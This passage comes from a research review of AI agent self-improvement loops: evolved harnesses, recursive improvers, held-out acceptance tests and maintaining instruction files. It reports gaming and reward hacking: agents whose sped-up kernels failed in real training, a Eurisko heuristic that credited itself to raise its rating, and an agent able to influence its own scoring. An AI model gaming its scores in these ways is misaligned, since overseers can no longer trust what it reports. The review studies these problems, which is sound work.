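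All 500 tasks come from the same 12 projects, so some of what the harness learned may apply only to them. In *Bad Genius*, HarnessCompass scored 64.0% on questions about financial documents and the original harness scored 68.0%, although the margins of error were wide. The team also switched off GPT-5.4's extended reasoning. With high reasoning and a similarly minimal harness, the same model solved 75.2% in Lin and colleagues' experiment, so some of the evolved procedures may do what the model could do by thinking longer.

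DarwinX's evolved harness solved 28 of its 41 test tasks with Opus 4.8, one more than Claude Code did with the same model.

Xia and colleagues go further by testing on different benchmarks. They ran the same kind of experiment on legal work and engineering design, and scores rose on every benchmark outside the search. The legal harness gained 1.1 points on its search tasks and 3.5 to 4.7 points on three other benchmarks of professional work, whereas overfitting would produce larger gains on the search tasks. The gain from Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench was much smaller, about nine tasks in 500.

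### Catching up with ordinary engineering

Xu's largest gain was on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of searching through a large collection of documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original 49-line harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and a broad search could produce so much text that the run crashed. The evolved harness scored higher because it cut long outputs short. On the other four new benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

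Shortening output will help on many tasks, but engineers already know about it. Codex scored 93% on the same benchmark. Xu found that the harnesses evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 performed about as well overall as Codex and Claude Code. So without human design, a strong model can now rebuild much of what engineers have put into these products. Reaching that level from a 49-line start doesn't show that the model can keep improving beyond it.

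Weaker models did less well, and GPT-5.6 Luna's edits lowered its average by 9.2 points. Its harness deleted old parts of the conversation to save space, sometimes including the user's request, and runs became longer as the agent searched for the missing information. Luna attributed the long runs to useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's system accepted any edit that ran without crashing. Requiring edits to pass tests on held-out tasks might have prevented this cut.

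### An independent retest

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four evolution methods from other teams, including AHE. They ran each method with GPT-5.4 on two starting harnesses and two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of banking tasks, for a total of 16 cases. Each original and evolved harness attempted every task eight times, so luck had less influence than in most of the earlier studies.

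The average success rate on test tasks rose in 10 of the 16 cases. AHE raised it in all four of its cases, by about 4 and 5 points on the banking tasks and 8 and 3 points on Terminal-Bench. This is better than the average gain of zero in the five-round experiment, perhaps because these searches ran for 20 rounds. But the test sets had only 27 and 20 tasks.

All 16 evolved harnesses also lost some tasks that the original had solved at least once. One raised the average success rate on banking tasks by 5.2 points, gaining 13 tasks but losing 10.

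Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With one of the starting harnesses, all four methods raised the success rate when moved from the banking tasks to a related customer service benchmark. All four lowered it when moved from Terminal-Bench to a new programming benchmark.

The objection about extra computation is harder to answer than the one about new tasks. Several of these studies report a single attempt per task, which rules out picking the best of several runs, but a harness can still make that attempt longer and more expensive. In the retest, eight of the 11 harnesses with a higher overall success rate also cost more per attempt.

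One case suggests that an evolved harness can beat extra attempts at the same price. An AHE harness solved 56.7% of the banking tasks at least once in four attempts, while the original harness solved 54.6% in eight attempts and cost more. At that level of success, the evolved harness saved roughly $2.65 per task, so the search, which cost about $1,235, would pay for itself after about 470 tasks. However, this comparison includes the tasks used in the search, so the saving on new tasks could be smaller.

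The gains may also shrink as models improve. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) compared harnesses running GPT-6-sol, a newer model, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminus-2, a harness designed by people, passed 280 of 356 attempts. AHE's harness passed 278, and the harness from *ModularRSI* (2026), which evolves five parts separately before combining them, passed 280. The study's own evolved harness passed 291, about three percentage points more than Terminus-2. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5.0, so games may soon leave little room for improvement too.

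## Whether a system gets better at improving itself

Self-revision compounds only if it improves both performance on new tasks and the improver, the agent or program that produces the revisions. The first can happen without the second, just as a carmaker can sell a better car every year without its design department getting better at designing cars.

Suppose a coding agent revises itself and goes from solving 40% of its tasks to 60%. To test whether it also got better at improving agents, a researcher could give the old and new versions $1,000 each to improve an unfamiliar agent that solves 30% of its tasks. If both versions bring that agent to 45%, the revision made the coding agent better at its own tasks but no better at improving agents. If the old version brings it to 45% and the new version to 55%, the revision also made the coding agent better at improving agents.

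Let $I_0$ and $I_1$ be the old and new improvers, $A$ the system that both start from, $B$ the budget and $J$ the score on held-out tasks. The new improver is better if

$$J(I_1(A, B)) > J(I_0(A, B)).$$

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) defines recursion by this kind of comparison, with the same starting point, earlier experience and budget. One successful comparison could be luck, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

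### Early programs that rewrote their own methods

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. His program AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers and then found less and less. Lenat thought this happened because the heuristics suited the simple concepts AM had started with and didn't change as the concepts did. His next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could rewrite another.

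Lenat won a national space-combat game tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that his program Eurisko had designed. But he regularly reviewed its results, threw out bad ideas and steered it towards better ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%. Without him, the program could go wrong, as when one heuristic gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries. Because Lenat's judgment was part of the process, the wins don't show whether the rewritten heuristics were any better at producing new heuristics.

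A later program, STOP, used a language model to improve other programs and then ran the improver on its own code. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models, according to the summary in *Dalek* (2026). An improver that starts out too weak can therefore make itself worse.

### Eight days of rewriting a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, guided by a score it can see. It stops when it has spent a fixed sum on tokens and on running its code, then hands in one solution. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites its code. The grade of a research agent $a$ is its average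 score on hidden data over $T$ tasks:

$$G(a) = \frac{s_1(a) + s_2(a) + \dots + s_T(a)}{T},$$

where $s_t(a)$ is the hidden score of the solution it handed in for task $t$. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by spending more.

In the main run, which took eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system kept seven and rejected the other 92 (93%), some because they didn't work at all. The seven came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The team also graded an agent that engineers at their company, Weco AI, had developed over two years, and it scored 0.749. Two other complete runs kept only two and four rewrites.

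The hidden grade greatly affected which rewrites the system kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the best version so far on the scores the research agent could see.

The first version always built on its highest-scoring solution and copied its whole history into most prompts. Some runs ended early because their prompts no longer fit in the model's context window. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on its best solution. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which made them 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a typical run.

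Srikanth and colleagues then tested three of the versions on benchmarks that had played no part in the search.

| Benchmark | First version | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Weco's engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
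| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final version outperformed the first version on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. Its advantage over the engineered agent is less clear. Its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are no larger than the random error, and its large lead on WeatherBench comes from three attempts at one task. Its lead on ALE-Bench is well outside the random error, but the engineered agent did no better there than the first version, so two years of engineering hadn't helped with that kind of work.

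The harness also helped other models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash, the cheap model used in the search, scored 1,858 with the final harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 with the first harness. But the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5 on MLE-Bench.

Most of the improvement had come by step 47. After that, only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose, which looks more like a plateau than compounding. The run also didn't test compounding in the stricter sense, where the improver itself gets better. Weco's engineered agent wrote all 99 proposals for changing the research agent and was not itself changed.

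### Less cheating, and some dead code

An AI agent can raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured it by asking agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They timed each kernel by itself and then as part of training a real model. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel ran faster by itself but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup during training.

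The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the first version to 39% at step 47 and 32% (12 cases) for the final version, although the search had never measured it. The Innermost Loop newsletter's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reported 63% and 34% from Weco's July announcement, but the paper's figures are more recent. The engineered agent's rate was 39%, only three cases more than the final version's, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting on hidden scores may have favored agents that don't rely on tricks, but the experiment doesn't show which rewrites lowered the rate.

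The final version also contained a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over the test runs, it never changed the choice. They can't tell which of the agent's other parts matter. A loop that tests every rewrite can still accumulate useless procedures, because it accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, and useless code doesn't lower the grade unless it uses up budget.

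Another addition repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. The repair was sensible, but it might have raised the agent's score without making the agent better at research. The agent could also affect how its own work was scored, and another agent might use that ability to cheat.

Weco has a commercial interest in these results. Its platform runs the same kind of search for customers, according to a profile accompanying Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*. Jiang is Weco's chief executive and one of the paper's authors.

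### Using the evolved agent as the improver

Srikanth and colleagues also tried the step-47 agent in the outer loop, in what they call the ignition test. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, three times with the step-47 agent and three times with the engineered one. All six runs began with the step-47 agent as the one to be improved.

The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineered one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineered one after about 40, but three runs each are too few to show that the evolved agent was faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would be too expensive.

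The grade may have been unable to distinguish the two improvers. The main run also ended at about 0.78, so there may have been little left to gain on those tasks. The test compared the evolved step-47 agent with the engineered agent that had rewritten it, but nobody compared it with its own first version. The step-47 agent might be a much better improver than that version and still only match the engineered agent.

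*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a more direct test. An improver revised a system, and a separate process then rewrote the improver. The original and rewritten improvers each made another round of changes to the same revised system, with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. This is the right comparison, but it covers only one system, so the 2.3-point difference could be specific to that system or due to luck.

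A better improver also doesn't guarantee that gains will compound, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. In another experiment in the same paper, six models improved by an average of 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Each gain was about 40% of the one before. If each new improver were also 47% more productive than the last, as in the direct test, each gain would be about 59% of the previous one ($0.40 \times 1.47$), so progress would still slow down. To keep the gains steady, each improver would have to be two and a half times as productive as the last.

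### An improver that can edit itself

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system edit the step that proposes changes, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code.

This matters most outside programming, because getting better at a task like writing poetry probably doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

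Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents predict whether conferences had accepted machine-learning papers and, in the same run, write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. These functions are formulas that determine which movements training encourages. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which required jumping. The table gives the median test results of five runs of 100 rounds each.

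| System | Paper decisions predicted correctly | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Original meta agent makes every edit | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier versions | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 59.0% | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, but not significantly better than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the tasks. In programming, where the original machine needed no adapting, the hyperagent solved 26.7% of Polyglot tasks and the original solved 30.7%. Making the improver editable therefore seems to replace some of the human work of adapting the system, but not to produce better results than that work does.

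The scores of 0% are also misleading. The starting agent failed every paper because it didn't give its answer in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning to use that format.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the ability to improve carried over to a new field. They took hyperagents from the finished runs and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent couldn't change during these rounds, so any difference had to come from what it had already learned.

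| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving itself comes from comparing an experienced meta agent with the original one. Both started with the same task agent and had the same number of rounds, but the experienced one did far better in a field it had never worked in. The meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons. One memory entry records that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and cut its accuracy to 52%, so the next edit corrected the problem.

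However, the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to check the format could have gained many of the 62 points from one fix. A test that started from a working grader would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues started one run from ProofAutoGrader, a good human-designed grader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. But they didn't give the original meta agent the same job, so the run doesn't show how much the earlier experience helped.

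The advantage of experience in other fields also shrank when the meta agents could keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, systems that began with an experienced hyperagent reached 64% and systems that began from scratch reached 61%, which isn't a significant difference.

### Training the improver as well

The systems above change code and instructions but not the model's weights. MASS, the method presented in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), changes both. It alternates between searching for better workflows and training the model on the results.

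A workflow in MASS is a written plan for a team of copies of one model. It specifies each copy's role, its instructions, what it must report back, and the order in which the copies work. The model carries out the plan, judges whether the result beats the previous best, and writes a new plan. After this search, the model does each task 18 times under its best plan and ranks the results. The researchers then train it on records of the best attempts, with the plan removed from the prompt. In the next cycle, the trained model carries out the plans, judges the results, and writes new plans.

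Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, went through two cycles of self-improvement, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged its work on three new research tasks. The judges preferred its work to the original version's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model 60.8% of the time. The second cycle therefore seems to have produced a larger gain than the first, as compounding predicts, but three tasks are too few to be confident. Results on public benchmarks were more modest. The score on ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, rose from about 29% to 32%, while the score on Terminal-Bench fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the range of noise.

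The model also became a better improver, although it had trained only on doing tasks. When the original model carried out plans written by both versions, the judges preferred the results of the trained model's plans 64% of the time. Because the same model carried out every plan, this comparison is close to the test for recursion. But the model had trained on most of the 12 tasks. The trained model had also carried out and judged its own plans during the search, so better judgment may account for some of the gain. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the results over two cycles, which combine changes to all three jobs.

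Judging probably wasn't the main limit on the search. The model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and then only to 93%. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the judge with GPT-5.5, the search improved less than when they also replaced the planner. The original model still eventually found a clearly better plan for 11 of the 12 tasks, so a weak planner slowed the search more than it blocked it.

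MASS also avoids the growing instruction file, because training turns the plan into a habit and nobody has to keep it in the prompt. Without a written plan, the original model handed work to another copy in one of 110 attempts. After two cycles of training, it did so in 87. But a bad habit might be harder to remove than a bad instruction, because a maintainer can't delete one habit from a model's weights the way they can delete a line from a file.

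### The ceiling set by a fixed evaluator

Self-revision can also stall because the test no longer distinguishes good versions from better ones. Suppose a loop scores each version on 100 tasks. A revision that halves the failure rate from 40% to 20% will almost certainly score higher than the old version. But if a revision halves it from 2% to 1%, the old version will score at least as well about 39% of the time. Once every version passes every task, the loop has no basis for choosing between them.

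Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues saw long searches stall in this way, and argue that the quality of the test limits how good the agent can become. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves the evaluator along with the agent. The evaluator stays fixed between checkpoints so that scores remain comparable. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it is more accurate on examples with known answers. The system then erases the old evaluator's scores and ranks the agents again.

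They tried this on scientific writing, which has no simple test of quality. With a similar amount of search, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of papers by the new system's writer and 21.8% of papers by a writer evolved against a fixed evaluator. Five times as much search raised the new system's rate only to 40.5%, so changing the evaluator improved the results, but the gains still leveled off. AI reviewers are also a doubtful measure of quality, since in the same project they accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones.

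The results on mathematical proofs were mixed. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed prover. But it wrote fully correct proofs for only 48.3% of problems, compared with 55% for the human-designed one.

The known answers also set a limit, because a new evaluator must agree with them more closely than the old one does. It can't be rewarded for detecting a quality they don't capture. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding other goals while keeping the known answers as a safeguard.

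An agent can get better at things its test doesn't measure, so the ceiling isn't absolute. For example, reward hacking fell during the AIDE² run even though no one had selected for that. But unmeasured qualities can also get worse, as safety did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

Self-improvement loops usually don't measure an agent's ability to improve itself. A loop that scores agents only on tasks will discard a version that is slightly worse at the tasks but much better at revising itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine partly avoids this by scoring each version on how well its descendants do, a method it takes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The drawback is the extra work of building and testing descendants before the system can score their parent.

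### What the field regards as established

In their September 2026 survey, Wen and colleagues conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing later ones. They find no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe their hyperagents in much the same way.

Retained improvements appear across many systems and benchmarks, but there is much less evidence that systems get better at improving themselves. That evidence comes mainly from a few small comparisons, including one in which the starting agent couldn't format its answers. The case for acceleration is weaker still. Self-improvement would accelerate only if a system's ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding more, and no experiment has followed a system through enough generations to measure both.

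## The case that selection and recorded reasons decide the outcome

The third view is that self-revision has no built-in direction. Suppose the accounts office notes which fraud led to the two-signature rule, counts the forgeries the second signature catches, and reviews the rule when the bank starts checking invoices itself. It can drop the rule once the count shows that the bank catches everything first. An office that does none of this will probably keep the rule indefinitely. Both offices had the same problem and wrote the same rule, so the difference comes from how they maintain it.

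If this view is right, changing how a maintainer tests, explains or retires procedures should change the outcome even when the model and the tasks stay the same. Researchers have tested this in experiments on agents. The evidence from organizations is older and much less controlled.

### Enabling and coercive rules

In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) tried to explain why studies of formal rules contradicted each other. More formal rules went with more stress and less job satisfaction in departments of an electronics firm and a radio station, but more formal procedures went with more satisfaction among forest rangers and physicians. Formal rules were associated with less innovation in most studies of service and non-profit organizations, but usually with more in manufacturing.

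Adler and Borys argue that researchers had measured how many rules people worked under but paid too little attention to what kind of rules they were. They distinguish coercive rules, which are meant to make employees comply, from enabling rules, which help them do the work. In an enabling system, people can fix a procedure that fails, see the reasons for its steps, understand how it fits into the wider operation, and depart from it when a case calls for that. For example, if a clerk notices that a required second signature catches nothing, a coercive system leaves the clerk only the choice to obey the rule or break it. In an enabling system, the clerk knows that the rule is meant to catch forged invoices and has a way to get it changed.

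This theory is about employees' attitudes, so it bears only indirectly on whether procedures get better. But a maintainer also needs two of its features, repair and visible reasons, to remove a rule safely.

NUMMI, a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota, is the best-known case of workers repairing their own procedures. It opened in 1984 in a California plant that GM had closed, and most of the workers it hired had worked there before. Under GM, engineers had timed the workers and set their methods. At NUMMI, the workers timed one another, compared methods and wrote up the best one as the standard until somebody found a better one. The work was at least as regimented as before, but the workers could change the standards.

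Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared NUMMI with two other plants in the late 1980s. NUMMI needed about 19 hours of labor per car, against 31 at GM's Framingham plant and 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant. It had about 45 defects per 100 cars, the same as Takaoka and roughly a third as many as Framingham. Detailed written standards therefore don't have to make a plant rigid and inefficient. The comparison doesn't show that workers' control over the standards caused the improvement, because NUMMI also had new managers, a Toyota-designed car and a commitment to avoid layoffs.

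Critics in the labor movement called the system "management by stress" because each improvement workers found could be used to speed up the line. In 1993, safety regulators cited the plant for paying too little attention to physical strain when it introduced a new model. A procedure can therefore improve on the measures its maintainers watch while wearing out the people who follow it, much as an automated loop can raise an agent's coding score but make the agent less safe.

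### Expiry dates

NUMMI's workers replaced standards when they found better ones, but this doesn't help with rules that nobody looks at. Schulz has proposed giving rules expiry dates or abandoning whole sets of them at once. Governments have tried expiry dates through sunset clauses, which end a law or agency unless legislators renew it.

About three dozen American states had passed sunset laws for their agencies by the early 1980s. Roughly a dozen later suspended or repealed them because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Idaho's case is more informative. Its administrative rules expired every year, but for a long time the legislature simply renewed them all together. In 2019 the legislature adjourned without renewing them, and the governor's staff had to decide which rules to reissue. By the governor's count, the state cut or simplified 75% of its rules that year. "Simplified"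 can include very small edits, but the contrast with earlier years is still large.

An expiry date seems to do little if renewing everything is easy. It works when somebody has to justify each renewal, which requires knowing what the rule was for. A coding agent could renew a 200-line instruction file in seconds, so an expiry date alone would probably do as little there as it did in Idaho before 2019.

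### An experiment with recorded reasons

Chakrabarti tested recorded reasons directly. He started with IFEval, a benchmark whose requests contain requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. For each request, he hid the two or three requirements and gave the maintainer only a vague summary of the task.

In each round, an executor answers using the current prompt, and a program checks some of the hidden requirements. The maintainer receives the type of failure, such as a wrong number of sentences, but not the correct number. It can then add or delete instructions. The maintainer starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, like a coding agent starting a new session.

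In one condition, each instruction has a comment that is shown to later maintainers but not to the executor. The comment records the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess about the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and guesses already ruled out. The table shows the results after 51 rounds in 184 tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both maintainer and executor. Excess size is how much longer the final prompt is than a reference prompt that simply states the hidden requirements.

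| Comments the maintainer reads | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Recorded reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The tasks didn't change during the experiment and the same model maintained the prompts, so whether a prompt accumulates instructions can depend heavily on what its maintainer knows about those instructions. Maintainers without comments also discarded most of a prompt at once about three times as often as those with comments (0.41 times per test against 0.14). These large cuts resemble the rewrites in real repositories.

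However, the prompts with comments were the right length but not good. Maintainers in both conditions closed only about a third of the gap between an empty prompt, which satisfied 22.2% of the requirements, and the reference prompt, which satisfied 85.6%. Many of their instructions must have been wrong guesses. In one test, the maintainer had ruled out 6, 7, 10 and 15 uses of the letter "e" and was trying 8. Real maintainers usually get more informative error messages than these maintainers did.

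### What the comments have to contain

Shorter, 15-round experiments help explain the effect. Chakrabarti measured excess size against the smallest prompt that worked about as well as the reference. The excess was 56.0% without comments and 12.7% with them. It was 35.9% when maintainers wrote comments that nobody could read, so nearly half of the reduction may have come from having to state a reason before editing.

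Comments copied from unrelated tests kept prompts as short as relevant comments did, but the resulting prompts satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. A maintainer can evidently keep a file short for bad reasons, and only the relevant comments kept prompts short without losing useful instructions.

In another run, prompts ended 84.1% over the reference length without comments, 83.6% over it with free-form explanations, and 6.0% under it with the structured comments. The benefit therefore seems to come from recording what earlier maintainers tried and how it turned out, more than from ordinary explanations, so adding a "because" to each line of a CLAUDE.md file may achieve very little.

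Chakrabarti chose the structured format after trying five others, so it could be tuned to this kind of test, but it also worked on two different sets of tasks. On requests from real users, comments cut excess size from 38.5% to 14.5%. On coding conventions, they took prompts from 1.7% over the reference length to 32.7% under it. The share of satisfied requirements did not fall in either case. Reading and writing the comments roughly doubled the tokens the maintainer used per round.

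The experiment shows only that records help maintainers who have no memory. Its maintainers never had a memory to lose, so it doesn't show that forgetting is why real files grow. The tests were also small and stable, with frequent feedback on every requirement. A rule for a rare emergency might go years without producing evidence to record in its comment, and a maintainer that deletes rules without recent support would delete it.

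### Stronger maintainers accumulated more

Chakrabarti found that better models did not solve the problem by themselves. He changed only the maintainer and ran 15 rounds on 64 tests.

| Maintainer | Prompt length without comments | Prompt length with comments | Effect of comments on requirements satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 times the reference | 1.0 times | −1.8 points |
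| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | +2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.7 times | 3.2 times | +8.3 points |

The strongest maintainer wrote the longest prompts. Perhaps it generates more possible causes for each failure and adds instructions for several of them. Comments helped it most, raising the share of satisfied requirements from 45.3% to 53.6%, the only statistically significant change of the three.

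Recorded reasons slowed the accumulation a lot but didn't stop it. Even with comments, Opus 5's prompts were more than three times the reference length after only 15 rounds. Those prompts also satisfied the most requirements, so some of the extra length may have been useful.

### Pruning real instruction files

The much smaller test on real repositories used 11 instruction files that maintainers had eventually rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a comment for every instruction. Another model then pruned the old file once, with or without those comments. An executor attempted 37 tasks from the project's later history, and two other models judged how well its work followed the instructions that had survived the maintainers' rewrite.

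| File | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the actual rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Old file, pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Old file, pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning removed more instructions with comments than without them, and the executor followed more of those that mattered. But the improvement over leaving the file alone was only 2.1 points, and the pruned file was still more than three times as long as the rewritten one. Oddly, removing seven of the 111 instructions led to a 4.5-point drop, while removing 19 led to the 2.1-point gain. Chance could explain some of this, since there were 11 files and one pruning run for each.

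The judges add to the uncertainty. When Chakrabarti labelled 25 cases on which they disagreed, he agreed with one judge 22 times and with the other twice.

### Accepting only changes that pass a separate test

Reasons help a maintainer decide what to try removing, while tests help it decide what to keep. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system built around a strict version of such testing. An agent carries a short strategy, a list of skills and a list of procedures, and the model rewrites all three after each batch of tasks. RSEA then scores the rewrite on separate validation tasks. It continues from the rewrite if the score hasn't dropped, but saves it as the best version only if it beats every earlier one, including the original agent with no lessons. If no rewrite does, RSEA returns the original agent.

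| Benchmark | Original agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| WebShop (score from 0 to 1) | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 |

On WebShop, Dynamic Cheatsheet's untested lessons made a reasonably good agent much worse. RSEA rejected every rewrite there and kept the original agent, so the small difference between RSEA's score and the original's is noise.

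Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the acceptance test matters more than the kind of lessons an agent stores. Their comparison of RSEA with Dynamic Cheatsheet doesn't quite establish this, because the two systems also write their lessons differently. When the researchers removed the separate validation tasks from RSEA on ALFWorld, the rewritten agent solved every task used to select it, but only 66.7% of the test tasks. With the validation tasks, it solved 67.3% of the test tasks. The perfect score on the selection tasks was misleading, but the acceptance test raised the score on the test tasks by less than a percentage point. The acceptance test seems useful as a safeguard on tasks where the lessons turn out to be harmful.

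A small validation set also weakens this protection against bad edits. Suppose an edit lowers an agent's true success rate from 50% to 45%. With 20 validation tasks, the edited version will outscore the original about a third of the time. With 200 tasks, it will do so about 15% of the time. A loop that tries dozens of edits will therefore accept some bad ones. RSEA had only 30 ALFWorld tasks to divide between learning and validation.

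A small validation set can still be useful if each task is run several times. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software ran each of 20 validation tasks five times. The system accepted two rounds of changes and rejected a third, and success on 40 test tasks rose from 66.0% to 80.0%.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared a range of self-revision methods. Broader search produced better candidate edits, but the acceptance rules didn't reliably distinguish lasting improvements from overfitting or harmful forgetting. This suggests that choosing between edits is a bigger obstacle than generating them.

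A loop with a strict rule can also fall into the competency trap, although RSEA can explore a little because it continues from rewrites that only tie.

### Checking that old abilities survive

Harness edits can also cause the capability erosion that Yu and colleagues measured. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this harness-level forgetting in *Harness Continual Learning*.

The losses can be severe. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) evolved harnesses on one kind of programming task and then another. After evolving on SWT-Bench, where agents write tests, the agents could solve almost none of the SWE-bench tasks, where agents fix code. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) changed the harness from outside and found that performance on earlier tasks fell by at most about 5% after changes to tools or skills, but by up to 34.7% after changes to the other agents an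 agent could delegate to.

Kang and colleagues guard against this with stored test cases from earlier tasks. Let $q(H,a)$ be 1 if harness $H$ passes stored case $a$ and 0 if it fails. The damage done by replacing $H$ with $H'$ is the number of cases that pass before the change and fail after it:

$$D = \sum_{a} \mathbf{1}\left[q(H,a)=1 \text{ and } q(H',a)=0\right].$$

The system accepts $H'$ only if it improves performance on the current task by a set amount, produces valid output, and keeps $D$ within a limit $b$. In one experiment, an agent learned four question-answering and mathematics tasks in turn, with 80 stored cases from each earlier task. Forgetting is the average drop from an earlier task's best score to its final one.

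| Old cases an update may break ($b$) | Final average score | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 points |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 points |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 points |

Stricter limits reduced forgetting, as intended, but allowing one broken case gave the best final score. The right limit also varied between experiments, and a maintainer can't know in advance which one that will be. With a different model on the same four tasks, having no limit worked much better than allowing no broken cases (76.10% against 70.65%). There was hardly any forgetting either way, and the strict limit may have blocked useful changes. On ALFWorld, removing the limit raised the final score by about one point but increased forgetting from 2.64 to 10.94 points.

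Kang and colleagues point out that even a limit of zero guarantees nothing beyond the stored cases. If an edit breaks 2% of an agent's old abilities at random, a sample of 80 cases has about a 20% chance of missing the damage. The guard is better at catching large failures. *SEAGym* (2026) describes one in the AHE system, where an edit changed how the harness built its messages and broke many old tasks at once. The final version still scored higher than the first, so comparing only those two would not have revealed the failure.

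### Turning written rules into automatic checks

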